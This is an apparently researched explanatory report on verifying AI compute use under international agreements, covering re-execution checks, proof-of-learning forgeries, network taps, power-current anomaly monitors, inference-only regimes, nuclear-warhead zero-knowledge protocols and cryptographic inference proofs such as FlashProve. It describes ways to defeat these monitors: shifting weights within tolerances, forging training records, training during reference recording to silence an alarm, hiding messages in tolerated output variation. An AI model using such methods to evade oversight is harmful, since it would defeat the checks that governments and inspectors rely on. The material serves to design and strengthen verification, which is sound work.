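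One remedy is for the trusted machine to pass a segment if the weights it computes are within some tolerance ε of the developer's. If ε is too small, honest developers fail and the check is incomplete. A larger ε weakens soundness, because a developer can alter the weights by up to ε and still pass. The tolerance also applies to each segment separately, so over 1,680 segments a developer might move the weights by roughly 1,680ε in a direction of its choice without failing any check.

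Tolerances work better for text that a finished model has produced. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by the hardware company Amodo, describes a pilot system that the company is building on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The system uses a method called DiFR, in which a trusted copy of the model gets the same seed and preceding text as the original and predicts the next token. Because the copy predicts each token from the original's text rather than its own, a mismatch caused by a near-tie does not affect later comparisons. The inspector can then check whether thousands of tokens contain more mismatches than rounding would explain.

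The other remedy is to make the software add numbers in the same order every time. The results are then identical down to the last digit, so the inspector can compare hashes. This slows training somewhat. Two AI developers, DeepSeek and Thinking Machines, have used such software for production training. DeepSeek reports a minimal slowdown, and Thinking Machines reports about 5 percent, which would add three and a half days to the 70-day run. The remedy also works only if the trusted machine has the same type of chip or can imitate it, and imitation may be much slower.

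In 2024 Megha Srivastava, Simran Arora and Dan Boneh found a way to get exactly the same training results on three different types of Nvidia chip. They trained at higher numerical precision than they needed, rounded often, and recorded which way the first chip rounded in close cases so that the second could round the same way. Their largest model had 117 million weights. The record of roundings takes up storage, and nobody knows whether the method would be practical for a model thousands of times larger.

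### Proof of learning and what replaced it

In 2021 Hengrui Jia and colleagues, most of them at the University of Toronto, published a re-running protocol called "proof of learning". They wanted a company to be able to prove that it had trained a model rather than stolen it. Their checker re-ran the segments of training in which the weights had changed the most, since a forger would probably have to make a large jump somewhere. They argued from experiments that forging a record would take at least as much computation as training the model.

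Other researchers soon found a way to forge one with less computation, and a later group that included several of the protocol's inventors found more ways. Broadly, the tolerance left room for invented checkpoints, and a forger could predict which segments the checker would choose. Choosing segments at random fixes the second fault, but the first is harder to fix because choosing a safe ε requires knowing how little computation someone would need to reach nearby weights by other means. The later group concluded that nobody could prove such a protocol secure without a better theory of how training works.

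"Proof of training data" (2023), by Dami Choi, Shavit and David Duvenaud, proposed a protocol for testing whether a particular set of data produced a model. The developer commits to its random seed in advance, so that it cannot pass off the weights of an earlier, hidden run as a random starting point. The checker also tests the model on its declared data, because a model does unusually well, for a short time, on examples it has just seen. If a checkpoint does no better on the last hour's declared data than on other data, the developer probably trained on something else. In experiments the protocol caught every known attack on proof of learning, but nobody has proved that it would catch a new one.

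In both protocols, the developer wrote the record that the inspector checked. Designers in 2026 want some of the evidence to come from devices that the developer does not control. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* proposes that recorders on a data centre's network cables send the inspector signed hashes of the traffic. Isolated machines would later re-run a random sample of the work, and the inspector would learn only the agreed results, as in Harack's design. Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually replace these machines, and Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) reports advances in applying such proofs to inference.

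Cankaya wants evidence detailed enough to identify every pass of data through a model, because a total such as training FLOP gives too little information about what a developer is doing. The system should also cost less than 10 percent as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1 percent, and operators should be able to add it to existing data centres within weeks or months. These are goals for a system that does not yet exist. Even a working system would produce mismatches, and a failed hash does not show whether a cosmic ray, a software fault or cheating caused it.

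### Looking for undeclared work

A developer can do all its declared work correctly and also train a secret model on the same chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) leaves checking the declared work to other methods and considers only how an operator could prove that its chips did nothing else. Large-scale secret training needs memory, electricity and communication between chips, and an inspector can try to measure each of these.

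*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* proposes a gateway that copies, hashes and timestamps everything that enters or leaves the data centre. The operator must later show that its declared jobs, given the recorded inputs, produce the recorded outputs. If every byte is accounted for, a secret job has no way to send out its results. Any variation that the inspector tolerates in the outputs could carry a hidden message, which is another reason to prefer exact matching.

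A recorder of this kind, called a network tap, diverts part of the light in an optical fibre. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya lists several unsolved problems for the faster cables inside a data centre. The remaining light may be too weak without amplification, a single message may be spread over several fibres, and nobody knows whether factories could make enough taps in time.

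An inspector can also limit how much data the chips exchange. When many racks of chips train one model, they have to share their updates to its weights. One update to a model with a trillion weights is a terabyte, at a byte per weight. Sending it over a connection limited to 10 megabytes per second would take about 28 hours, while sending a million tokens of text would take a fraction of a second. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports experiments in which bandwidth limits separated training from inference. But some newer training methods exchange far less data, though little evidence exists about how well they work for the largest models.

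Memory checks are meant to catch secret work that stays inside a rack. The inspector sends the rack as much random data as its memory can hold and then asks for it back. Random data cannot be compressed, so a rack that returns all of it had no room left for a half-trained model. The operator then reloads the approved model and resumes work. The check works only if the inspector knows how much memory the rack has, including its drives. In an early test on a single rack, the procedure took about 24 hours and left more than 100 terabytes unwiped. Moving the drives out of the rack might reduce the time to less than an hour.

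### Measuring the current that a chip draws

Power is the easiest of the three to measure without seeing any data. Training and inference load a chip differently, which changes the current it draws. Earlier researchers used labelled examples to build a classifier that tells them apart. Stefano Gargiulo and Gabriel Kulp reached 97 percent accuracy this way, but the detection rate fell to between 48 and 88 percent for one type of disguised training that was missing from their examples. A second test, which looked for each update to the weights, raised that detection rate to at least 98 percent.

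Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, took the opposite approach and trained a program only on examples of permitted work. Kimpson clamped a sensor around a power cable of one H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current, at about 200,000 readings per second. During this time the chip was idle, ran inference on a small language model, trained the model openly, or trained it in one of five disguised ways. Some disguises mixed training with inference, and others changed the timing or power use of the training.

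The program analysed the current in five-second windows, each summarised by 25 numbers that describe the current's pattern but not its size. It was an isolation forest, which repeatedly splits the data at random points. Unusual windows take fewer splits to separate from the rest, so they get higher scores. The program learned only from idle time and inference. Kimpson set the threshold at the 95th percentile of window scores from separate recordings of permitted work.

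For every type of disguise, the program flagged at least 99.9 percent of the windows that contained training. Kimpson then ran it as a continuous monitor on a day of recordings not used to build it, raising an alarm whenever the program flagged three of five successive windows. The recordings included 188 complete episodes of training hidden among periods of inference, each lasting between five seconds and four minutes. The monitor detected all of them, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

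At that rate, a data centre with 100,000 chips would have about 11,000 false alarms an hour. This estimate is based on a single false alarm, which happened while the chip was idle. The test day included less than half an hour of declared inference, which is what most chips in a real data centre would be doing. There were no false alarms during that time, but it was so short that the true rate during inference could still be as high as 6.3 an hour on each chip, or 630,000 an hour across the data centre.

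Inspectors could investigate only bursts of alarms. If false alarms are independent, 11,000 an hour would average about three per second, whereas 1,000 chips that start training together should set off about 1,000 alarms within a few seconds. But a heatwave or a software update might also disturb thousands of chips at once, and an experiment on one chip cannot show how often that would happen.

The more serious weakness is the reference, the recordings of permitted work that the program uses to learn and to set its threshold. Kimpson found that when the reference left out idle time, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 percent of the time the chip was idle, so an inspector would know something was wrong. But when idle time was missing from the recordings used for learning and present in those used to set the threshold, the threshold rose so far that the monitor raised no alarms and missed all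 188 episodes.

An operator could cause a silent failure of this kind by training while the inspector records the reference. The threshold is the score that only 5 percent of the recorded windows exceed, so if training makes up 5 percent of them, the threshold rises to the level of training. Adding 18 training windows to 340 legitimate ones was enough to hide the disguise that most resembled permitted work. An inspector who tested the monitor by running training openly might miss the failure, because the monitor still flagged more than 99 percent of open training. The test would have to use training that is almost as hard to recognise as the hidden kind. Inspectors therefore need to control what the chip does while they record the reference. Nuclear inspectors face the same problem when they need a genuine warhead for comparison.

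An alarm shows only that the chip did something undeclared. When the chip did undeclared work unrelated to AI, the monitor was in alarm 99.8 percent of the time. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in a nuclear inspection, which starts an inquiry but may have an innocent cause.

These are very good results for a first experiment, but the model had only 168 million weights and ran on one chip. None of the disguises was designed to defeat this monitor, and they did not include the type that was hardest to detect in the earlier studies. A company that serves many models to millions of customers would also have far more kinds of permitted work to record.

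### Whether to allow only inference at first

If governments agreed to pause AI training today, they would probably have to close data centres and confirm the closures with inspectors and satellites. The blogger David (in Somerville) (2026) points out in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that better verification tools would let the data centres reopen for inference. People who work on these tools disagree about whether checks on inference should come first.

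The best-known plan to start with inference is Plan A, a scenario in *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026). The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published it in July. In the scenario, the United States and China delay AI that far surpasses humans from 2030 to 2040. *AI 2040* presents this as a recommendation, not a prediction. Monitored data centres would at first run only approved models, and training would resume once inspectors could check it. Operators would remove the fast network between racks, limit the speed of the remaining network and regularly wipe the chips' memory. Taps would record the traffic, and a separate server would re-run samples of it.

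The group's most optimistic estimate is that 0.1 percent of the world's AI computing would escape monitoring. In that case, slowing secret training on the monitored chips by much more than 1,000 times would have little added benefit, because at a 1,000-fold slowdown the unmonitored chips could already do about as much secret training as all the monitored chips combined.

Restricting the operator to approved models also avoids a mathematical obstacle. Suppose the operator could run any program, and the inspector had to judge from the code whether it was training a model. Rice's theorem, proved in the 1950s, shows that no procedure can decide correctly, for every possible program, whether what it computes has a given property. If the operator may run only programs on a short list, the inspector just has to confirm that each one is on the list.

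Daniel Reuter and colleagues have proposed a rule that an inspector could apply without seeing the code: each output must be reproducible from fixed weights, a small input and a small amount of computation. A million tokens of text take up about 2 megabytes, while a step in the middle of training a model with 405 billion weights would need a 4.9-terabyte checkpoint as input, over two million times as much.

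In *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (1 December 2026), Elizabeth Lui warns against staking most of the technical and political effort on inference-only verification. The alternative is to check that training follows agreed rules, such as a limit on FLOP. Lui considers this arguably harder, but it would allow some training to continue. She still wants work on inference checks to go on, and she does not want governments to move straight to checks on training.

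There are good reasons to check only inference at first and ban training. An approved model does not change, so re-running its work takes little data, and a ban avoids arguments about how to count training FLOP. But a ban is a much larger concession for a government than a limit on training. Developers could not retrain a model to correct a dangerous fault, and safety research that involves training would have to stop. If nobody developed checks on training during the ban, governments could end it only by allowing training they could not verify.

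The line between inference and training is also not always clear. In reinforcement learning, the model's attempts at problems are inference, and only the updates to the weights are training. AI agents that look for better training algorithms use inference too. A rule that allows only inference could therefore take effect without slowing AI research, and a secret project could use the results.

Neither approach is ready. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* considers much the same measures as Plan A, and its author knew of no prototype that met the necessary standards. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 ways of monitoring or controlling inference. Commercial technology already exists for fifteen, but none was adequate against a highly capable state that runs the data centre itself. Amodo reports that the startup Lucid Computing is now letting a government-funded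 team attack such tools on racks of H100 servers and will publish the failures as well as the successes.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that governments need not wait for these technical schemes. American and Chinese inspectors could start sooner by working inside the leading laboratories, with access to the buildings and to code, messages and records of chip use. Reading a laboratory's messages might show them why it ran a job as well as what the job was. But inspectors would also learn most of the laboratory's secrets, and a government willing to accept that would need hashes and sealed machines much less.

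The AI Futures Project has since suggested a smaller first step. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that companies regularly report how much of their computing goes to AI research, safety research and serving customers, and that outside auditors check the figures. Lifland argues that almost any restriction short of switching off the chips depends on such reports, because a company could otherwise do the forbidden work on unmonitored chips. This step does not require choosing between the two approaches, and companies could begin before governments have agreed on anything.

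## Comparing nuclear warheads without learning their design

Nuclear-armed states that agree to destroy warheads face the same conflict between inspection and secrecy as governments that open their AI laboratories to inspectors. The inspector has to confirm that an object is a real warhead before the host takes it apart, since the host could otherwise dismantle a dummy and keep the real one. But the host will not show how the warhead works, because a rival could look for weaknesses in it and another country could copy it. Fichtlscherer, Kemp and Brandt (2026), in *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification*, add that the Non-Proliferation Treaty is widely thought to forbid sharing such information. Past treaties between Washington and Moscow mostly avoided the problem by counting missiles and bombers.

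### Attributes and templates

In *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston compare two ways an inspector can check a warhead. In an attribute check, the two sides agree on properties that a warhead should have, such as a minimum mass of plutonium, and an instrument reports whether the object has them. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on attribute checks that tested for the presence of plutonium, a minimum mass of it, and the right mixture of isotopes (forms of an element whose atoms differ in weight).

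A host can exploit an attribute check because it knows exactly what a fake needs to pass. If the agreed minimum were 2 kilograms, a host could remove almost half the plutonium from a warhead containing 4 kilograms of it and still get a "yes". Raising the minimum to 3.9 kilograms would prevent this, but would also reveal to the inspector roughly how much plutonium the warhead contains.

A template check compares the object with a reference warhead of the same type that both sides accept as genuine. Missing plutonium would show up as a difference, and nobody would have to state the correct amount. However, the inspector needs a genuine warhead for reference, and the measurements have to be detailed enough to reveal its internal structure. Designers of both kinds of check have usually hidden the measurements behind an information barrier, which is equipment that shows only the result and that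 both sides have to trust.

### A zero-knowledge proof with marbles

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced such proofs in the 1980s for mathematical statements. Physics World's *Nuclear inspection protocol inspired by game of marbles* explains the idea with an everyday example.

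Alice has two cups, each holding 30 marbles. She wants to prove to Bob that the numbers are equal without telling him what they are. Out of his sight, she puts 70 marbles into each of two buckets. Bob then chooses which cup she empties into which bucket, and counts 100 marbles in each. He already knew he would find 100 if Alice was honest, so he learns nothing from the count about how many marbles were in the cups.

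Now suppose the cups hold 30 and 45 marbles. Alice's best plan is to put 70 marbles in one bucket and 55 in the other, and hope that Bob pairs them with the cups as she intends. Half the time he will pair them the other way and find 85 and 115. If they repeat the game with freshly filled buckets, her chance of going undetected falls to a quarter after two rounds and to one in 32 after five.

### Bubbles instead of marbles

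*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, which Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston published in 2014, replaces the cups with warheads and the buckets with neutron detectors. A generator fires fast neutrons through the warhead. Some parts stop more neutrons than others, so the neutrons that emerge form an image, much as X-rays do. Each detector is a tube of gel containing tiny droplets of liquid. A neutron can turn a droplet into a bubble that stays visible, so the bubbles record the count without electronics.

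An earlier paper by the same three researchers, *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier*, describes the procedure:

1. The inspector picks a reference warhead from a deployed missile. The two sides bring it, in a sealed container, to the place where the other warheads await inspection.
2. They agree on a total, N_max, which is the number of bubbles a detector would collect with nothing in the beam.
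3. The inspector announces the angles and detector positions to use.
4. The host works out in private how many bubbles, N_exp, each detector would gain behind a genuine warhead. It preloads the detector with N_max − N_exp bubbles and covers it so that nobody can see them.
5. The inspector chooses at random which set of detectors to use with which object.
6. After the exposure, the inspector counts the bubbles. Behind a genuine warhead, every detector should have about N_max.

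In this invented example, N_max is 1,000 and the substitute has a core that lets more neutrons through:

| Detector position | Preload | Genuine warhead adds | Total | Substitute adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behind the centre | 700 | 300 | 1,000 | 450 | 1,150 |
| Behind the edge | 200 | 800 | 1,000 | 800 | 1,000 |

Neutrons arrive at random, so a real total would rarely be exactly 1,000. The count of random, independent events follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean, so the standard deviation here is √1,000, or about 32. A genuine warhead would hardly ever produce a total of 1,150, which is almost five standard deviations above 1,000.

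The random variation could reveal the design if the host preloaded the detectors with exact numbers of bubbles. Suppose it put exactly 700 in the central detector and exactly 200 in the one at the edge. Only the bubbles from the measurement would then vary, with a standard deviation of √300 (about 17) at the centre and √800 (about 28) at the edge. After enough inspections, the inspector could work out the secret counts from these figures. The host therefore has to make the preloads random too, by exposing the detectors to neutrons. The variances of the two exposures add up to 700 + 300 at the centre and 200 + 800 at the edge. All the detectors then have the same average and spread, so the inspector could have generated an equivalent set of numbers on a computer without the inspection.

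A host with a fake warhead could preload the central detector with 550 bubbles to match the fake. But if the inspector uses that detector on the reference warhead, the total will be 850. With one fake and one reference, the host gets the pairing it wants half the time, as Alice did.

The inspector can also test several objects at once. In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) worked out the host's best strategy for cheating in a test with one reference, nine test objects and ten sets of detectors. If five of the objects are fakes, the host needs the inspector to give them the five matching sets, which is only one of 252 possible choices. The host does better by faking all nine, because then only the one genuine set has to go to the reference, a one-in-ten chance. If a wrong pairing has a 10 percent chance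 of passing unnoticed, the host escapes detection with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 19 percent. A second round with new preloads cuts this to under 4 percent.

### Tests with steel, lead and uranium

Philippe and colleagues built a small version of the system at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory. Their "warhead" was a pattern of two-inch steel and aluminium cubes under a cover, with a row of seven detectors behind it. They exposed one correct pattern and four wrong ones ten times each, adding up the bubbles to reach an N_max of 1,191.

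The totals for the correct pattern varied about as much as chance predicts. The detectors clearly detected a pattern with left and right swapped, one with an extra steel cube and one with a steel cube missing. A pattern with a single aluminium cube in place of a steel one was the hardest to detect. A correct pattern would look at least that different about once in 77 tests, so this fake would fail a test with a 5 percent false alarm rate but pass one with a 1 percent rate. More exposures would make it easier to distinguish from the correct pattern.

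A more basic limitation of fast neutrons is that they pass through different isotopes of an element in much the same way. A host might therefore replace weapons-grade plutonium with the less valuable kind from power reactors. In *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence*, Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian (2017) tested a way to detect such swaps. Each isotope absorbs photons at its own energies and then emits photons again. The researchers sent a beam of photons through the object and onto a foil containing the same isotopes. The more of an isotope the object contains, the fewer photons at that isotope's energies reach the foil, and the fewer the foil emits in response.

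The host makes the foil and keeps its composition secret, so the inspector cannot work out from the glow how much of the isotope is in the warhead. But if the same foil glows differently behind the reference and the test object, the two objects differ. The researchers used plates of depleted uranium between layers of plastic, which stood in for explosives. For the fakes, they replaced uranium with lead sheets of almost the same mass per unit area:

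| Object compared with the reference | Difference, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Genuine object, measured again the next day | 1.7 |
| All uranium replaced by lead (two tests) | 7.9 and 9.8 |
| Thicker object, all uranium replaced | 10.7 |
| Thicker object, half the uranium replaced | 4.6 |

An alarm set at three standard deviations would have caught every fake and passed the genuine object. Each measurement took about an hour. Real warheads are much thicker, so the same equipment would take hundreds or thousands of times longer to measure them. Vavrek and colleagues estimate that a purpose-built facility costing about $5 million could check one uranium design in 15 to 20 minutes per angle, and the most difficult plutonium design in about five hours.

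This method is not strictly zero-knowledge, because the inspector sees the foil's whole spectrum and might be able to calculate the secret quantities by combining several of its peaks. The host can add plates of warhead material to the beam so that any such calculation gives only an upper limit on them.

Slow neutrons can also tell isotopes apart. In *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (Engel and Danagoulian, 2019), molybdenum and tungsten stood in for two isotopes of plutonium, and measurements of about five minutes per object detected fakes with the wrong proportions. A box designed to mimic the reference cylinder matched it from the front, but not when the researchers turned both objects by 45 or 90 degrees. If the inspector chose the angles at random, a fake that passed would be very hard to design. But a warhead's explosives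 could weaken a beam of slow neutrons about a thousandfold, so the host would first have to remove the plutonium core.

*Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) has since reported a test on real highly enriched uranium. Uranium-235 absorbs many neutrons with an energy of 8.8 electronvolts. A neutron's travel time depends on its energy, so a simple circuit counted neutrons in only two periods, a short one when those near 8.8 electronvolts arrived and another when the arriving neutrons had energies at which uranium absorbs few. The ratio of the two counts was 0.372 for the enriched uranium and 0.482 for a depleted-uranium fake, a difference of six standard deviations. That result uses only the two days on which the neutron source was steady. The objects were also thin plates with very different enrichment, and the team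 has not yet tested plutonium or a fake with the wrong shape.

No treaty has used any of these methods. New START, the last agreement limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. The radiation measurements it allowed were simple neutron counts, mainly to confirm that an object was not nuclear, according to *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues, 2024). According to Kowitt and colleagues, no state has yet tried to confirm warhead dismantlement under an agreement with another state.

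### What a matching result leaves open

The protocol guarantees secrecy only if the inspection goes as planned. *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise* (Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues, 2015) gives the conclusions of a panel from the Sandia and Los Alamos weapons laboratories that reviewed the protocol in 2014. If the neutron source failed to switch on, the inspector would see the preloads, which are a negative image of the warhead. A slightly misplaced warhead would reveal some of its edges, and a tiny error repeated over many inspections could slowly reveal more.

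One remedy is to shuffle the detectors before anyone counts the bubbles, since one wrong count from any detector is enough to fail an object. Another is for the host to look at the results first. Glaser and Goldston (2015), in *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, suggest photographing the detectors and leaving the film undeveloped while the host checks whether the detectors reveal secret information. If the host then releases the detectors, the inspector can develop the film to check that nobody has changed them. The film is a physical version of the cryptographic commitments that a laboratory could make about its computing logs.

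Repeated measurements can also leak secrets, even when each one returns only a single number. One number says little about an object's shape, but Fichtlscherer and colleagues developed a way to reconstruct a symmetrical object from many such numbers, taken from different positions. They left out the secret foil, and including it would make reconstruction harder. Engel and Danagoulian use a new foil for each angle, so the inspector always has more unknowns than measurements. Inspectors who can run many tests on a secret AI model could collect information in the same way, so an agreement would have to limit the number of tests as well as what each one reveals.

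Inspectors also need to know that the detectors work. Bubble detectors have no electronics to tamper with, and the inspector can test them afterwards with a known neutron source. But if every object were an empty container and every preload were zero, all the totals would still match. The Sandia panel suggested that inspectors bring a fake of their own, which a working system should reject, but the rejection would reveal part of the preload. For AI, the evidence comes from chips, network recorders and sealed machines, most of which are far more complicated than a bubble detector.

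The reference warhead is the largest gap in the 2014 protocol, because a match proves only that two objects are alike. Taking the reference from a deployed missile helps, since a country has good reason to keep real warheads on its missiles. If a tenth of a large missile force carried fakes, an inspector who picked three missiles at random would have a one in 1,000 chance of getting only fakes. A mixture of real and fake warheads would fail the comparison. To be fairly sure of planting a fake reference, a host would therefore have to put fakes on nearly all its missiles, which would leave it almost disarmed. But the inspector needs a reference for every type of warhead, and the 2014 protocol requires that reference to be present at each later inspection, so someone has to guard it for as long as the treaty lasts.

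An inspector of AI models would not need to guard the reference, because a short hash of an approved model's weights identifies it exactly. Inspectors would have more difficulty establishing that the developer really uses the model with this hash. They could copy the missile method by choosing a server at random while it is answering customers and hashing the weights in its memory. Even then, inspectors can conclude that an object is a weapon if it matches a deployed warhead, but they cannot conclude from a matching hash that the tests behind a model's approval were any good. For claims about how a developer trained or ran a model, cryptographers are trying to replace the comparison with a zero-knowledge proof of the computation itself.

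None of these methods can find a warhead that the host has not declared. Glaser and Goldston call this problem very important and treat it separately. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) presents a software prototype that uses commitments and zero-knowledge proofs to track declared warheads without revealing sensitive operational data. Such a system would make it harder for a host to change its declaration later, but a warhead missing from the records would not appear in any proof. The same limit applies to AI models and chips that a developer does not declare.

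## Cryptographic proofs about AI training and inference

An inspector who re-runs part of a developer's computation needs a trusted machine that can hold the developer's weights. A cryptographic proof would make that machine unnecessary. The developer runs the computation on its own chips and sends the inspector a proof file, which an ordinary computer can check without the weights. In 2026 such proofs became fast enough to use on samples of a large model's answers, but nobody has yet produced one for a large training run.

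### From a matrix to a short proof

Most of the arithmetic in a language model is multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. Suppose the weights W have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and the input X has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Each entry of the product Y is found by multiplying the numbers in a row of W by the matching numbers in a column of X and adding the results, so the first entry is 1 × 5 + 2 × 7 = 19. The full product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50).

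A checker can test Y without repeating the multiplication. It picks two random numbers, say 2 and 5, and uses them to combine the columns of X:

(5 × 2 + 6 × 5, 7 × 2 + 8 × 5) = (40, 54)

Multiplying W by this pair gives (148, 336). Combining the columns of Y with the same random numbers should give the same result, and it does. If the developer had changed the 50 in Y to 51, the second number would have been 341. The checker would have missed the change only if the second random number had been zero. For two 10,000-by-10,000 matrices, computing the product the ordinary way takes a trillion multiplications, while this test takes 300 million.

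Proof systems do this arithmetic in a finite field. In the simplest kind, the numbers are 0 to p − 1 for some prime p, and any result of p or more is replaced by its remainder after division by p. If p is 101, then 148 becomes 47 and 336 becomes 33. The arithmetic has no rounding, and the probability that a false result passes the check is easy to calculate. With p = 101 it is one in 101, and real systems make it far smaller by choosing their random numbers from a much larger set.

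The drawback is that 148 and 47 now look the same, much as a 64-bit counter that restarts from zero can make a huge training run look small. A proof must therefore also show that no true value is large enough to wrap around. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a proof system whose p is about 2.1 billion and gives such bounds for every step. Counts can wrap around too. A proof about 16,384 tokens looks up some 700 billion values in tables, and a wrong value that appeared exactly p times would be counted as appearing zero times. Sable therefore splits the lookups into batches smaller than p.

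The test above requires the checker to know W. To avoid this, the developer first commits to the weights, and then uses a method called sumcheck to reduce each claim to a question about a single number. Take the claim that 1 × 5 + 2 × 7 = 19. The line w(t) = 1 + t passes through the two weights at t = 0 and t = 1, and x(t) = 5 + 2t does the same for the inputs. The developer multiplies the lines and sends the result:

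g(t) = (1 + t)(5 + 2t) = 5 + 7t + 2t²

The checker confirms that g(0) + g(1) = 5 + 14 = 19. It then picks a random t, say 10, and asks for w(10). The developer answers 11 and proves that this agrees with the committed weights. The checker computes x(10) = 25 itself and confirms that g(10) = 11 × 25 = 275. A developer who claimed a total of 20 would have to send a different quadratic, and two different quadratics agree for at most two values of t. For longer sums, each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of 1,024 products takes ten rounds.

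To prove that w(10) is 11, the developer uses an error-correcting code. Before making the commitment, it expands the weights into a longer list, so that any two different sets of weights give lists that differ in many places. The checker then needs to see only a small random part of the list, which in Sable is 153 positions.

A model also performs operations other than multiplication and addition, such as rounding. The designers list the permitted input-output pairs for these operations in a table, and the developer proves that every pair it used is in the table.

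The developer and checker do not have to exchange messages. The developer can instead get the "random" numbers by hashing everything it has sent so far, and it can change them only by starting again with different data. Because it can start again many times, each attempt to cheat must have a tiny chance of success. In Sable that chance is about one in 2¹⁰³, so a developer that made 2⁶⁰ attempts would still have only about a one in 2⁴³ chance of succeeding.

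These techniques do not hide the weights by themselves. In the small example, anyone who knows x(t) can divide g(t) by it to recover w(t). Solberg calculates that Sable, which does not mask its messages, would reveal a secret model's weights after about 20,000 proofs, so for now it suits models whose weights are already public. To hide the weights, a zero-knowledge system adds random masks to everything the checker sees.

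### FlashProve

On 2 November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a zero-knowledge system for proving inference. Anthropic built it with researchers from EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare, and they tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a public mixture-of-experts model from Meta. The model has 400 billion weights but uses only about 17 billion of them for any one token. The prover processes only those weights and streams them through the chip in pieces, so it can run on a single H100.

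The developer first computes a commitment to the weights, which takes about 39 minutes. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the H100 then proves about 110 tokens per second. A request of 1,024 tokens, the longest the system accepts, needs an 18.78-megabyte proof, which an ordinary processor checks in about 17 seconds. FlashProve takes about nine seconds per 1,000 tokens, while *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the only earlier proof for this model took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens.

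FlashProve's speed depends on proving many requests together. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports 111 tokens per second for batches of 24 requests but only 17 for a single request. One commitment can cover about 16 million requests before the masks that hide the weights run out.

The figure of "110 tokens per second" is also less impressive than it sounds. Solberg points out that by default a FlashProve proof confirms only one token, the model's first choice to follow the given text. A batch of 24 therefore takes nearly four minutes to confirm 24 tokens of output. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but by a looser standard. Solberg built a competing system and so has an interest in pointing this out, but the difference matters to an inspector who wants to know whether a model wrote a whole answer. Sable's proofs cover the whole answer, including where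 it stops and any random choices the model made.

Solberg compares both systems with zkLLM, which Haochen Sun and colleagues published in 2024:

| | zkLLM | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights used per token | 13 billion | 16 billion | 32.5 billion |
| Text processed | 2,048 tokens | 24 × 1,024 tokens | 4,096 tokens |
| Time to prove | 803 seconds | 223 seconds | 92.5 seconds |
| Hides the weights? | Yes | Yes | No |

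After adjusting for model size and text length, FlashProve and Sable are both more than 40 times faster than zkLLM, though the comparison is rough because the systems ran on different chips. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports a talk by Bing-Jyue Chen, of the University of Illinois, on how quickly the computation needed for proofs has fallen. It calls real-time proofs for the most advanced models increasingly plausible in the coming years.

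### Proving one request in a thousand

Pogorelec reports that FlashProve's proofs still take about 72 times as much GPU time as ordinary serving, and about 94 times as much as serving at the heaviest tested load. A data centre that uses 100,000 chips to answer customers would therefore need at least 7 million more to prove every answer.

An inspector could instead ask for proofs of a random sample of one in 1,000 requests. This would add roughly 7 to 9 percent to the cost of serving (72/1,000 to 94/1,000), just under the 10 percent ceiling in Cankaya's goals for monitoring equipment. Proving one request in 10,000 would bring the added cost under Cankaya's ideal of 1 percent.

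Suppose a provider's data centre answers a million requests a day, and an inspector picks 1,000 of them at random for the provider to prove. If the provider secretly used a different model for 3,000 requests, the inspector would have a 95 percent chance of picking at least one of those. A single false answer would almost certainly go undetected. The day's proofs would take up about 19 gigabytes, and one computer could check them in under five hours. The provider must commit to all its answers before it learns which ones it has to prove, which is practical because FlashProve generates proofs after the model has answered.

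Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help check limits on the pace of AI development. They would fit an agreement like Plan A, which at first allows data centres to run only approved models. But the company calls the release "intermediate progress", and Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic працює над системою для підтвердження ідентичності моделей штучного інтелекту* that neither Anthropic nor any other laboratory plans to deploy it.

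### What the Lean proofs cover

An inspector who relies on FlashProve has to trust a complicated program, and AI wrote much of it. 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 开源 FlashProve 系统*, reports that Claude did most of the work, including a 114-page paper on the protocol. Because people may find Claude's choices hard to audit, the team proved the main guarantees in Lean, a proof checker. The Lean files make up about 95 percent of the published material.

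The Lean proofs establish that the protocol is complete, sound and zero-knowledge. Here formal verification is checking a tool for compliance verification.

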